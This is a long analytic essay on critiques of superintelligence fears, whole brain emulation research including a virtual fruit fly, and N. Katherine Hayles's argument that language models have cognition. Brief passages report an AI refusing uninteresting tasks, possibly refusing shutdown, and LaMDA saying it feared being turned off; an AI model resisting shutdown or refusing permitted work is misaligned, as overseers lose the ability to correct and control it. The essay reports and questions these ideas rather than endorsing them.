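In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) explained only the fear of superintelligence. He began with an example that Elon Musk had given to a journalist, in which an AI told to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to do this better until it destroys civilization and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought the machine behaved like a technology company. It pursues one goal, grows exponentially, wipes out its competitors and recognises no outside authority. It also lacks what psychologists call insight, because it never considers whether its plan is a good idea. He concluded that the billionaires who feared such a machine had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

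Chiang's evidence is the likeness itself and some examples of how companies behave. Uber persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings. This example is good evidence of how Uber behaved, but it doesn't show why anyone fears AI. Chiang also mentions a case that doesn't fit his theory. Mark Zuckerberg ran Facebook under the motto "Move fast and break things", so by that theory he should have been among the most frightened, yet Chiang describes him as "pretty complacent about AI".

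Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He avoids telling patients that they are projecting unless he knows them very well. When a woman says her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, then be shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them. Alexander also shows how easy it is to find such likenesses, giving the example that one could say physicists imagined black holes because star physicists suck up the money that ought to go to the humanities.

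Alexander also objects on historical grounds. He credits the worry to Nick Bostrom at Oxford and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time, and says Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs took it up late. He could have gone back further, to Good in 1965 and Wiener in 1960. Wiener's bottle factory example comes from business, which gives Chiang some support, but his other examples come from war games and a ghost story.

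Some of Alexander's readers protested that Chiang was writing about capitalism and wasn't disputing anyone's views on AI. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also says that the fears, though probably sincere, don't "reflect a real threat", and a resemblance alone can't establish that. In a later essay for the New Yorker, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", he examines the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes his conclusion that the more closely one examines it, "the less plausible the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes". That argument doesn't depend on any opinion about the psychology of billionaires.

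### The eugenics genealogy

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They traced the goal to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical reply, explains them roughly as follows:

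| Movement | Central idea |
| --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create, or become, new kinds of mind |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better (a community that Yudkowsky founded) |
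| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

The genealogy starts with Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist who wanted to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. It reaches transhumanism through Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who popularised the word in 1957. In the 1990s, genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. Gebru and Torres call the movement that welcomed this prospect the second wave of eugenics. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) lists Gebru and Torres's sources as writings by leading figures, investigative reports on projects and funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

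They criticize both the utopia and the apocalypse that people associate with AGI, calling them "two sides of the same coin". Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, likewise traces AI's boosters and its "doomers" to common origins. Uploading comes up as one of the things transhumanists want, but it isn't the main subject.

The evidence is strongest on recent people and money. In September 1998, Vinge, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the singularity on an extropian mailing list, in posts collected as Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association the same year. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, met their early investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. So a small group who knew each other did help to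 start the race for AGI, and some of them also spread the fear of it.

The link to Galton is harder to interpret, because he also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which doctors use every day without sharing his views on breeding. To show that eugenics still matters to AGI, Gebru and Torres need evidence of the same attitudes today. They quote discriminatory statements by leading figures and point to support in these circles for Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and IQ. This shows that some prominent people hold such views, but not that companies are building AGI because of them. A firm that hopes to sell a machine able to do most office jobs has a financial motive regardless of those views.

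Brennan mainly objects that the label groups people who disagree. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with today's knowledge, and he wants to halt research indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that people who delay it are letting the sick and hungry die. Brennan concedes that the label helps outsiders see what the two men have in common, much as a medieval peasant would need to hear about liberal democracy to follow a quarrel between Republicans and Democrats. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan says it isn't unusual for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

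Gebru and Torres anticipated part of this. According to Jaiswal, they say these ideologies drive the race even though many people working on AGI don't share them. The objection applies better to Torres's other writing, where Brennan finds that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Torres also favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is awkwardly close to the policy that Yudkowsky, on the other side, wants.

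Torres has also called TESCREALism a secular religion that atheists invented to replace the one they had lost. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. Brennan's point about motives is fair, but the example is unfortunate, because the manifesto describes its humanism as religious and its aim as establishing a new religion.

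Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the genealogy from Galton. They say that engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has specified what it should and shouldn't do. They would prefer engineers to build systems for defined purposes.

### Becker's billionaires

In *More Everything Forever*, the science journalist Adam Becker (2025) also criticizes both the hope and the fear, along with plans to settle space. He argues that such futures appeal to technology billionaires because they make the growth of a business look like a moral duty. According to his publisher, Becker shows that there is no good evidence these futures will come about, and finds that the ideas come from "shallow futurism and racist pseudoscience". Readers can accept either the argument about evidence or the one about origins without accepting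 the other.

Becker's book opens with Yudkowsky, whose ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality (Farrell, 2025, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*). Yudkowsky is a good example of someone who holds both the hope and the fear, but an odd representative of the billionaires, since he wants to shut down the research they are paying for. *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a favourable review on Soft Machines, describes Becker as fair to the people he criticises and says he gives them plenty of space to speak. A less satisfied reader on dw2blog (2025) gives "three cheers" for his account of their self-righteousness, but says he refutes weak imitations of the real concerns about AI that its designers can't control.

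### Fear without uploading

Some people came to fear superintelligence by routes other than transhumanism. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He worries that machines may become more intelligent than people and take control. The fear is easy to associate with transhumanism because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both interested in immortality as well as extinction.

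Part of Hinton's reason is a difference between computers and brains that counts against uploading. Engineers can copy a network's weights, so what one copy learns can be shared with all the others. He argues that the strengths of the connections in a brain are useful only with that brain's own cells and wiring, and would be useless on any other hardware. He has joked that engineers have achieved immortality, but not for Kurzweil. Hinton's position is close to Hayles's view that a human mind can't be separated from its body. It makes him more afraid of superintelligence, because people can't share what they learn the way the machines can.

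## 2008–2026: Brain emulation research and the role of the body

Even if Hinton is right that a brain's connections would be useless on other hardware, someone might also copy the properties of its cells and run everything on a computer. Since 2008 researchers have been finding out how much they would have to copy, and how well such copies of small animals' brains work.

### The 2008 roadmap

In May 2007 Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute invited experts on neuroscience, microscopy and computing to discuss whether anyone could emulate a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, developed the discussion into a plan. They set aside consciousness and personal identity, and asked what engineers would have to do:

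1. Scan. Technicians chemically preserve a brain, slice it and photograph the slices in enough detail to follow the thinnest nerve fibres, which are 50 nanometres across or less.
2. Interpret. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where neurons signal to each other, and estimates how each cell and synapse works.
3. Simulate. A computer runs the resulting model and connects it to a robot or to a simulated body in a simulated environment.

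Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished an emulation from a simulation. Suppose that a brain in state x receives an input I, moves to its next state by a rule f, and produces an output O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the brain if it also changes state by the same rule as the brain, apart from how the states are labelled. A phone may show the same time as a clockwork watch all day, but it does not emulate the watch, because it runs on a different mechanism that does not need winding.

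*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. By this definition, Rothblatt's mindclones would be simulations.

Sandberg and Bostrom did not know how much detail an emulation would need, so they listed eleven levels. The last column below gives their estimate of when a million dollars would buy enough computing speed for a human brain, if supercomputers kept improving at the same rate.

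| Level | What the model represents | Calculations per second | Year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | High-level information processing | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels within neurons | 10²² | 2033 |
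| 6 | Chemicals produced by metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | Not estimated | Not estimated |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants chose levels 4 to 6. Level 5 needs about a billion times the computing speed that Moravec estimated for the brain in 1988. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, a billion dollars would buy the necessary speed around 2049, but a million dollars would not buy it until 2068.

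Whole-brain emulation assumes that at some level the finer details stop mattering. Engineers can emulate an old computer by keeping track of its bits, without modelling the currents in its wires. A turbulent fluid has no such level, because small disturbances affect the whole flow. Sandberg and Bostrom say that if the brain has no such level either, emulating it is infeasible. Hayles treats the separation of information from matter as a habit of thought, but Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as a hypothesis that experiments could refute.

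### From wiring to behaviour

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom noted that researchers still lacked detailed measurements of the neurons' electrical behavior, probably because the cells are so small. The map shows where one neuron makes a synapse on another, but not whether the synapse excites or silences the second neuron, or how strongly. If researchers don't know whether each of just 20 connections excites or silences, more than a million (2²⁰) different circuits fit the same map. Some signals also bypass the synapses. By 2008, researchers had discovered that the worm uses protons as a signal in its defecation rhythm.

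By 2025 researchers had about ten connectomes (complete wiring diagrams) of the worm's nervous system and could record roughly half of its neurons at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models that join the nervous system to a simulated body now reproduce some of the worm's behaviour. But nearly forty years after the first map, researchers still have no general way to work out what a circuit does from its structure alone.

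The fruit fly offers better evidence for uploading. In 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues then used it to build a simulation, which Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes. They used software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether that neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, but its voltage leaks away between them, and it fires only if the voltage reaches a threshold. Inputs that arrive close together are therefore more likely to make it fire.

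When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and are needed for a fly to start feeding, according to the paper's abstract as Futurism quotes it. The model had no body, hormones or learning, so for some simple responses, wiring plus a rough guess about each cell is enough to predict which neurons are involved.

Mammal brains are much harder to map. In 2025 researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of its brain. The block contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than the fly's brain, but software found 523 million synapses in it, roughly ten times the fly's number. People have checked the software's tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons. Cutting out a block also severs the fibres that enter and leave it, so the map doesn't show where many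 of the signals come from.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who led the 2025 assessment, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and having people correct the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Tracing software has since improved greatly, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. The images of one human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte disks. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

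In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main constraints on the field to be computing power and money for scanning. The 2025 summary says the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms". No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm, and physical limits restrict recording from a whole living mammal's brain. Moravec's surgeon could check the program against living tissue, but people who scan a dead brain have to infer what its cells did from their appearance.

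### The fly that Eon built

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* relayed the claim that a complete brain emulation was controlling a virtual body. In Eon's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, then walks on and eats. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering and also helped write the 2025 assessment, had worked on the project. The company's technical account shows where each part came from:

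| Part | Origin |
| --- | --- |
| Central brain | Shiu's 2024 simulation |
| Vision | A second model built from the connectome, with little effect on behaviour |
| Taste and touch | The team chose which sensory neurons sugar and dust would activate |
| Commands to the body | A few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain, and feeding neurons, with effects set by hand |
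| Walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Body | A published model with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

The brain model and the virtual body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly tastes sugar, the brain model determines whether the feeding neurons fire. When it walks, the brain model affects its speed and direction, but the trained controllers move its legs. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, which reprints the announcement, attributes the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". This description is reasonable for the decision to feed, but not for the way the fly walks. Eon Systems is more careful in its technical account, where it says the work doesn't prove that structure alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

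In *The digital sphinx*, University of Washington biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues responded by connecting a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. They kept the worm's network fixed and trained other networks to translate between it and the fly's body, rewarding leg movements that resembled a real fly's. The virtual fly walked even though worms have no legs, so a realistic walk is poor evidence that the right brain is controlling the body.

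In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu told the magazine that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The Transmitter also reports that Eon used trial-and-error training to connect the brain and body, whereas Eon says it set the links by hand. One of the experiment's reviewers noted that Eon's claims came with no scientific paper or code, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which account is right.

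The reviewers found weaknesses in Brunton's experiment too. Her team hadn't shown that the worm's network was irrelevant, because they hadn't tried replacing it with a random one. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and the trained networks may have used that rhythm to time the fly's steps. One reviewer suspected that the same approach would be harder with behaviour such as navigating by sight.

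The experiment is a strong objection to treating the walk as proof of an upload, but it is less relevant to feeding, where Eon's claim rests on the 2024 model. Eon could test the feeding claim by shuffling the fly's connections and leaving everything else unchanged. If the shuffled fly still stopped to eat when it tasted sugar, the connectome would not explain the behavior.

### How much of the body a copy needs

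Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that accurate behaviour requires simulating the brain and only some parts of the body. Like Moravec, they expected an emulated person to need a body of some kind. They recognised that the spinal cord learns, so a copied brain with a standard spinal cord might be almost paralysed for months while the two adapted to each other. But the human cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, so scanning it too would add little work.

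They expected the body's chemistry to be manageable too. It involves some 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, and their levels mostly change over seconds or longer, much more slowly than neurons fire. They were more worried about the brain's own neuromodulators, over 200 chemicals that change how neurons respond and so affect mood and learning. Emulators would probably have to include all of these, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still leave them out.

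Newer research on flies gives the body a larger role. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents the first map to join an adult fly's brain to its ventral nerve cord, which resembles our spinal cord. The neurons that control movement or hormone release in one part of the body respond mainly to sensors in that same part, and longer circuits link these local loops. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* says the findings, published in Nature in June 2026, challenge the idea that control is centralised. Eon's fly has no simulated nerve cord and uses trained controllers in place of these loops. Copying only a fly's brain therefore leaves out much of what controls its legs. However, the nerve cord is also made of neurons, and researchers mapped it in the same way as the brain.

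Whether a copy needs hormones and learning depends on what it is meant to do. The 2024 model predicted a feeding response without them, but a real fly that has just eaten may ignore sugar that a hungry one would accept. A model without hunger can't reproduce that difference. A human copy that couldn't learn would not remember a conversation from the day before. Beyond such clear cases, Zanichelli and colleagues say, nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

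This evidence supports Hayles's view that a brain needs a body to work normally, but not her objection to the idea that a mind is a pattern. When researchers find that thought depends on something in the body, they can try to add it to the model, for example as joint angles or hormone levels. A simulated body is also information, and if a mind worked well with one, that would be evidence for Moravec's view. Hayles could reply that a simulated body isn't a real one.

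In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue that having a body and moving it around is not enough for embodiment. As in Maturana and Varela's account, a living thing has to keep itself going, and it also helps determine what its body can sense and do. A phone can warn its owner that the battery is low, but running out of power does it no harm. Eon's fly eats virtual banana, but by this standard it isn't embodied because it can't starve.

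An engineer could give the fly a store of energy and delete the fly when the store ran out. Beaulieu and Kriegman would object that the engineer had still decided in advance what could affect the fly. They quote the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, who pointed out that an electronic valve that also responds to heat or vibration is a bad valve, whereas a self-organising system may use any such effect. This is a serious problem for emulation because an animal may depend on something its emulators left out, as the worm depends on protons. But the problem is how much detail to include, and Sandberg and Bostrom had already said that emulation would fail if no level of detail was enough.

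They also suggested training an animal before scanning its brain, for example by teaching a fly to avoid a certain smell. If the trained fly's emulation avoided the smell and emulations of untrained flies did not, the emulation would have preserved something that one fly had learned. This experiment would come closer to testing uploading than anything Eon has shown. Nearly every fly feeds and grooms, so a virtual fly that does both doesn't show that it preserved anything particular to one animal.

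## 2017–2026: Hayles's later case that language models have cognition

Unlike Eon's virtual fly, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, doesn't have even a simulated body. It is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Hayles argues that language models have cognition, though someone who knew only her 1999 book might expect her to deny that they have anything like a mind. She reserves the word "thinking" for conscious beings and has developed cognition as a broader idea.

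### Cognition without consciousness

In *Unthought* (2017), Hayles defined cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". This definition is closer to MacKay's idea of information than to Shannon's. For example, a captain's wife interprets a telegram about a wreck by connecting it with her husband's voyage, a step that Shannon's measure leaves out.

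The definition doesn't mention consciousness, and much of the book concerns what people do without it. In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Hayles distinguishes conscious thinking from the implicit cognition that controls practised movements and the nonconscious cognition that picks out patterns. She cites an experiment at Johns Hopkins University in which people used a joystick to move a cursor to a dot while the equipment rotated each movement by 20, 40 or 60 degrees. Implicit learning levelled off regardless of the angle, but conscious learning took longer when the angle was larger, so the two kinds of learning seemed to rely on separate systems.

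Hayles also thinks people and machines share cognition. Hayles (2018), *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, describes a cognitive assemblage as a network in which people and devices pass information and interpretations to one another. For example, drivers in Los Angeles form a cognitive assemblage with the computers that control the city's traffic lights. In 1999 she had described a similar case, a navy crew who steered their vessel with charts and calculators.

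### Five criteria

In the later essay, Hayles makes the definition more precise by listing what a living thing has to do to count as cognitive:

1. Sensing. It receives information from its surroundings.
2. Interpreting. It selects among options, so it can make mistakes.
3. Responding flexibly. Tree frog embryos usually hatch on schedule, but the biologist Karen Warkentin saw some burst out of eggs that a snake already had in its mouth.
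4. Anticipating. At night the Cornish mallow turns its leaves towards the place where the sun will rise, and it can go on doing this for a few days without sunlight.
5. Learning. Monica Gagliano's team repeatedly dropped sensitive plants, which fold their leaves when something disturbs them. The plants stopped folding their leaves, and those trained in dim light still kept them open a month later.

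The evidence about plants is disputed. Another researcher couldn't reproduce an experiment in which Gagliano's team trained peas, and the team replied that the lighting had been different.

Hayles wants the criteria to exclude mechanisms that only run through an automatic feedback cycle. A thermostat clearly fails the criteria, but Ashby's homeostat is harder to place because it searched through its own settings until it found some that worked.

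Her simplest living example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards food and away from poison by following changes in their concentration. She relies on Chris Fields and Michael Levin's theory that the bacterium needs an internal standard to make these distinctions. Maintaining the standard takes energy, so bacteria don't waste energy on differences they can't act on. The differences they do detect are therefore meaningful to them, even though bacteria have no brain.

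Hayles also describes an experiment in which Yitzhak Pilpel's team gave *E. coli* the sugar lactose, followed by another sugar, maltose. After several generations, the bacteria switched on their genes for using maltose as soon as they encountered lactose. When the team stopped supplying maltose after lactose, later generations lost the response. Hayles compares this to Pavlov's dogs, but concedes that a genetic change is adaptation, not full cognition. A dog learns within its own lifetime, whereas the bacterial population changed over generations without any single bacterium having to learn. The experiment is therefore poor support for her view that every living thing has some cognition.

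Hayles uses a frog without a brain as an example of behavior without cognition. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger removed frogs' brains and put acid-soaked paper on their bellies. A frog would try to wipe the acid off with one leg, and if Pflüger cut off that leg, it used the other. Hayles says the response was automatic and showed no flexibility, anticipation or learning. But switching legs seems at least slightly flexible, and Pflüger didn't try to teach the frog anything, so his experiment can't show that it was unable to learn. Whether a response counts as cognitive depends on how much flexibility a critic requires, and the same difficulty comes up with language models.

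### A conceptual environment

Hayles admits that a language model can't sense the computers it runs on, but says it senses a "conceptual environment", meaning the representations it has built from human writing. It interprets these through a network of correlations, where "cat" is related to "kitten" much as "adult" is to "child". Its responses vary with the context, and can vary even when a user repeats the same question. It can anticipate what people will believe, such as where someone will think her glasses are after a friend has moved them from the table where she left them. It learned to use language from examples. Hayles concludes that language models meet a modified version of the five criteria.

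The modification matters most for the first criterion. A bacterium detects sugar that is already in the water, but a model produces its own representations, so using them is more like remembering than sensing. Hayles would have a stronger case if she counted the user's question, which comes from outside and changes what the model does. Different answers to the same question are also weak evidence of flexibility, because engineers usually add some randomness to the choice of words, and randomness alone can produce varied answers. A model's ability to give suitable answers to different questions is better evidence.

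Hayles thinks language models differ from people in having no emotions or desires. She attributes some of their mistakes, such as errors about how much a stack of coins weighs, to their never having had a body. She thinks they have a kind of awareness, but it is so unlike human awareness that she prefers not to call it consciousness. She also thinks they don't have selves in the human sense, because they lack lasting memories, physical experience and a social life.

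Hayles thinks these differences make language models useful observers. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular species perceives it. People can study a bat's Umwelt but can't live in it, and Hayles says language models are now in the same position with ours. In the unSILOed Podcast episode *Bacteria to AI*, she said that a technology able to see the human Umwelt from outside and describe it "has never happened before".

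The comparison with zoologists studying bats is imperfect, because zoologists have their own senses and instruments, whereas the models Hayles describes learned about people from what people wrote. A model may still detect patterns in that writing that the writers missed. Liu and colleagues used language models in this way to study how novelists write about machines, and Hayles notes that biased results from computers have encouraged research into people's unconscious biases.

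### ChatGPT reads Henry James

In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles wrote about Helen, a fictional network that takes an exam in English. In October 2024 she gave ChatGPT 3.5 a similar test, asking it in several sessions about Henry James's story *The Figure in the Carpet* (1896).

In the story, a novelist named Hugh Vereker tells a young critic that a single idea runs through all his books and that nobody has noticed it. The critic's friend George Corvick claims to have found it, but dies before he can publish it. Corvick's widow knows the secret but dies too, and her second husband has never heard of it. Critics have never agreed about what the story means, so ChatGPT had no standard answer to repeat. Hayles also saw a parallel with ChatGPT's own position. She thinks the sense of being a self runs through nearly everything people write, but a language model has to work out what that sense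 is without having it.

The results were mixed:

- In one session, ChatGPT gave Vereker's name to the young critic and said that the novelist had no name.
- Its explanation for Corvick's success was that he had "a fresh perspective and an open mind". Hayles found little support for this in the story.
- When she suggested that the hidden figure might be a joke on James's part, it accepted the idea but softened "joke" to "playful commentary".
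- When she asked what the story had to do with the human sense of self, it listed four points, among them that Vereker's dismissal of the review wounds the critic's self-esteem and that the critic's own sense of self blinds him and leads him to false assumptions. Hayles wrote that if a student had produced this, "I would easily have given it an A".

She says the last answer shows "beyond doubt" how extensively language models have modelled human behaviour and motives. It does show that the program could connect a general idea with particular events in a plot well enough to satisfy an experienced teacher. But she was the only marker, knew that a machine had written the answer, and had no student essays to compare it with. A great deal of criticism of the story is also available online, and the question told ChatGPT what theme to look for. In a better test, several teachers would mark answers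 about an unpublished story without knowing which ones came from students.

Readers can't repeat the sessions exactly either. In a review of Hayles's book *Bacteria to AI*, Larsen (2026) quotes Hayles's own worry that nobody else can verify a critic's quotations from ChatGPT.

Hayles interprets the mistakes generously. Critics call the story's narrator "unnamed". She suggests that ChatGPT noticed the paradox that "the unnamed" is itself a kind of name, and that this disrupted its grasp of all the other names. A simpler explanation is that it mixed up the characters. She could have tested her explanation by asking ChatGPT about other stories with unnamed narrators and seeing whether it confused their characters more often than usual.

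She is also inconsistent about what programs write about themselves. When ChatGPT's answers distinguished it from human beings, she took this as a sign that it strongly realised it wasn't human, though elsewhere she allows that its programmers may have supplied stock answers about its limits. She is wary of a conversation published by Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, in which another language model, LaMDA, wrote that it had feelings and feared being turned off. She notes that philosophers would say LaMDA had merely picked up the words from its training text, but the same objection applies to ChatGPT's statements that it differs from humans.

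Hayles disputes the "stochastic parrots" argument, which holds that text from language models has no meaning except what readers project onto it. She replies that a system using only next-word probabilities could never construct an argument or write a working program. But ChatGPT does produce its text by choosing likely next words. The correlations Hayles describes are part of how the network predicts those words, so she can defend her account of them without denying that it works by prediction.

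### What has dated

Hayles wrote that a language model forgets everything when a session ends, and she expected engineers to try adding memory and robot bodies. By 2024 OpenAI was adding a memory to ChatGPT that kept information between conversations. The program saves notes and retrieves them later, while the network itself stays the same. Her description therefore still fits the network but no longer fits the product. Notes alone wouldn't give ChatGPT a self by her standards, because she also requires emotions, physical experience and a social life.

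Many models now accept pictures and sound as well as text, which weakens the claim that their world consists only of words. ChatGPT 3.5 was already an old model when Hayles tested it, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. Some of her technical statements were wrong when she made them. She says that GPT-4 has been used to predict how proteins fold, but the article she cites came out a month before GPT-4.

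Hayles told Damiani in April 2025 that parts of *Bacteria to AI* were "already obsolete". She had since read that many language models rely on rough rules of thumb and not on reasoning as such. She also said that a language model picks a probable word where a human writer picks a precise one, which calls into question reading its texts closely for the significance of each word, as she had done with ChatGPT's answers about James.

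### Cayley's objections

John Cayley, who has written poetry with computers for decades and teaches literary arts at Brown University, argues in his 2024 essay *Literature* that text is only a trace of language. People also speak, hear an inner voice as they read and address each other as living bodies. Language models learn from standardised text, which he calls orthotext, so he doubts that they produce language at all. One of his examples is Russell Hoban's novel *Riddley Walker*, whose narrator writes "Scatter my datter". A reader who sounds out the phrase hears "data" and a joke that correct spelling would lose.

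Cayley (2026) answers Hayles's 2018 essay in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Codependents*. He rejects the idea that a writer and a computer form a cognitive assemblage, because the computer handles only formal symbols and has no access to what they mean. He prefers to say that the writer becomes codependent with the machine. He illustrates this with a short program he wrote that reads its own code, breaks it into words and prints 256 of them more or less at random. The output gave him new thoughts about the philosopher Henri Bergson, but the program got nothing from him.

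In 2018 Hayles called the computer a co-author of Nick Montfort's *Taroko Gorge*, a program that fills gaps in a poem with random choices from lists of words. She said the program "knows" its data structures and its rules for selecting words. Cayley replies that Montfort knew these things and wrote them into the program. His argument is persuasive for small programs like this one, and Hayles's later criteria for cognition support it, since *Taroko Gorge* neither anticipates nor learns.

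Cayley's case against cognition in language models is weaker. He points out that they work with fragments of words, and asks whether the words people see in their output are really there. But a printed page consists of letters, and nobody doubts that it contains words. He also says he can't identify a feedback loop between a language model and its user. In a conversation, though, the user reads an answer and changes the next question, which changes the next answer. Cayley himself describes an exchange from June 2026 that he called helpful. He asked the language model Claude about a sentence in his article, and it replied that the sentence slightly overstated its point. He decided to keep the sentence, but the reply had affected what he considered, even if he was the only one who understood it.

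His deeper objection is that digital symbols can't mean anything to a machine that has no body and doesn't live in time. If he is right, nothing a language model does could show that it understands, and better interpretations of James wouldn't help Hayles. But he also says that people can't interpret what happens inside these models, so it is hard to be sure that nothing there is connected to meaning.

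### Bacteria to AI

In *Bacteria to AI*, Hayles (2025) brings humans, other living things and some computers into what she calls an integrated cognitive framework. She mainly wants people to stop thinking they are superior to the rest of nature, a belief she blames for much of the ecological crisis. She wants them to see themselves as symbionts, organisms that live in close dependence on others, and to include AI among their partners.

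Reviewers mostly welcomed the book. Catherine Bowden, in BSLS's *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, finds its case for nonconscious cognition convincing but its discussion of GPT-3 "slightly dated". Library Journal's *Bacteria to AI* warns that the book's jargon may put off some readers. Larsen is enthusiastic about all but the last chapter, which she had hoped would explain how these forms of cognition work together.

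That question becomes pressing when their aims conflict. According to Larsen, Hayles suggests that a creative AI should be free to refuse problems it doesn't find interesting, but also wants regulations to protect human safety. A program that refuses to write a poem does no harm, but it is harder to regulate if it may also refuse to shut down. In *N. Katherine Hayles's Bacteria to AI* (Hayles, 2025), a blog post about page 99 of the book, Hayles discusses the environmentalist James Lovelock, who imagined future machines that would be free of human commands but still eager to enlist people in keeping the Earth cool. Her five criteria can't be used to predict whether machines would have this aim, because a system could meet all five and have any purpose.

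### Has she changed her mind?

In most respects Hayles is applying what she wrote in 1999. She already thought that consciousness was a small part of the mind and that people shared their thinking with tools. Her view of ChatGPT is also much like her view of Helen, who had physical machinery but no human experience. She told Damiani that people learn language with bodies that breathe, and that AI has "a completely different form of embodiment".

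Hayles is now more sympathetic to the idea that life could do without a biological body, which she used to treat with suspicion and listed as the first assumption of the posthuman. She now calls AI "a way to evolve life by means other than life". She accepts that language models aren't autopoietic, since they don't make or maintain themselves, but argues that they belong to life's family tree because living things produced them.

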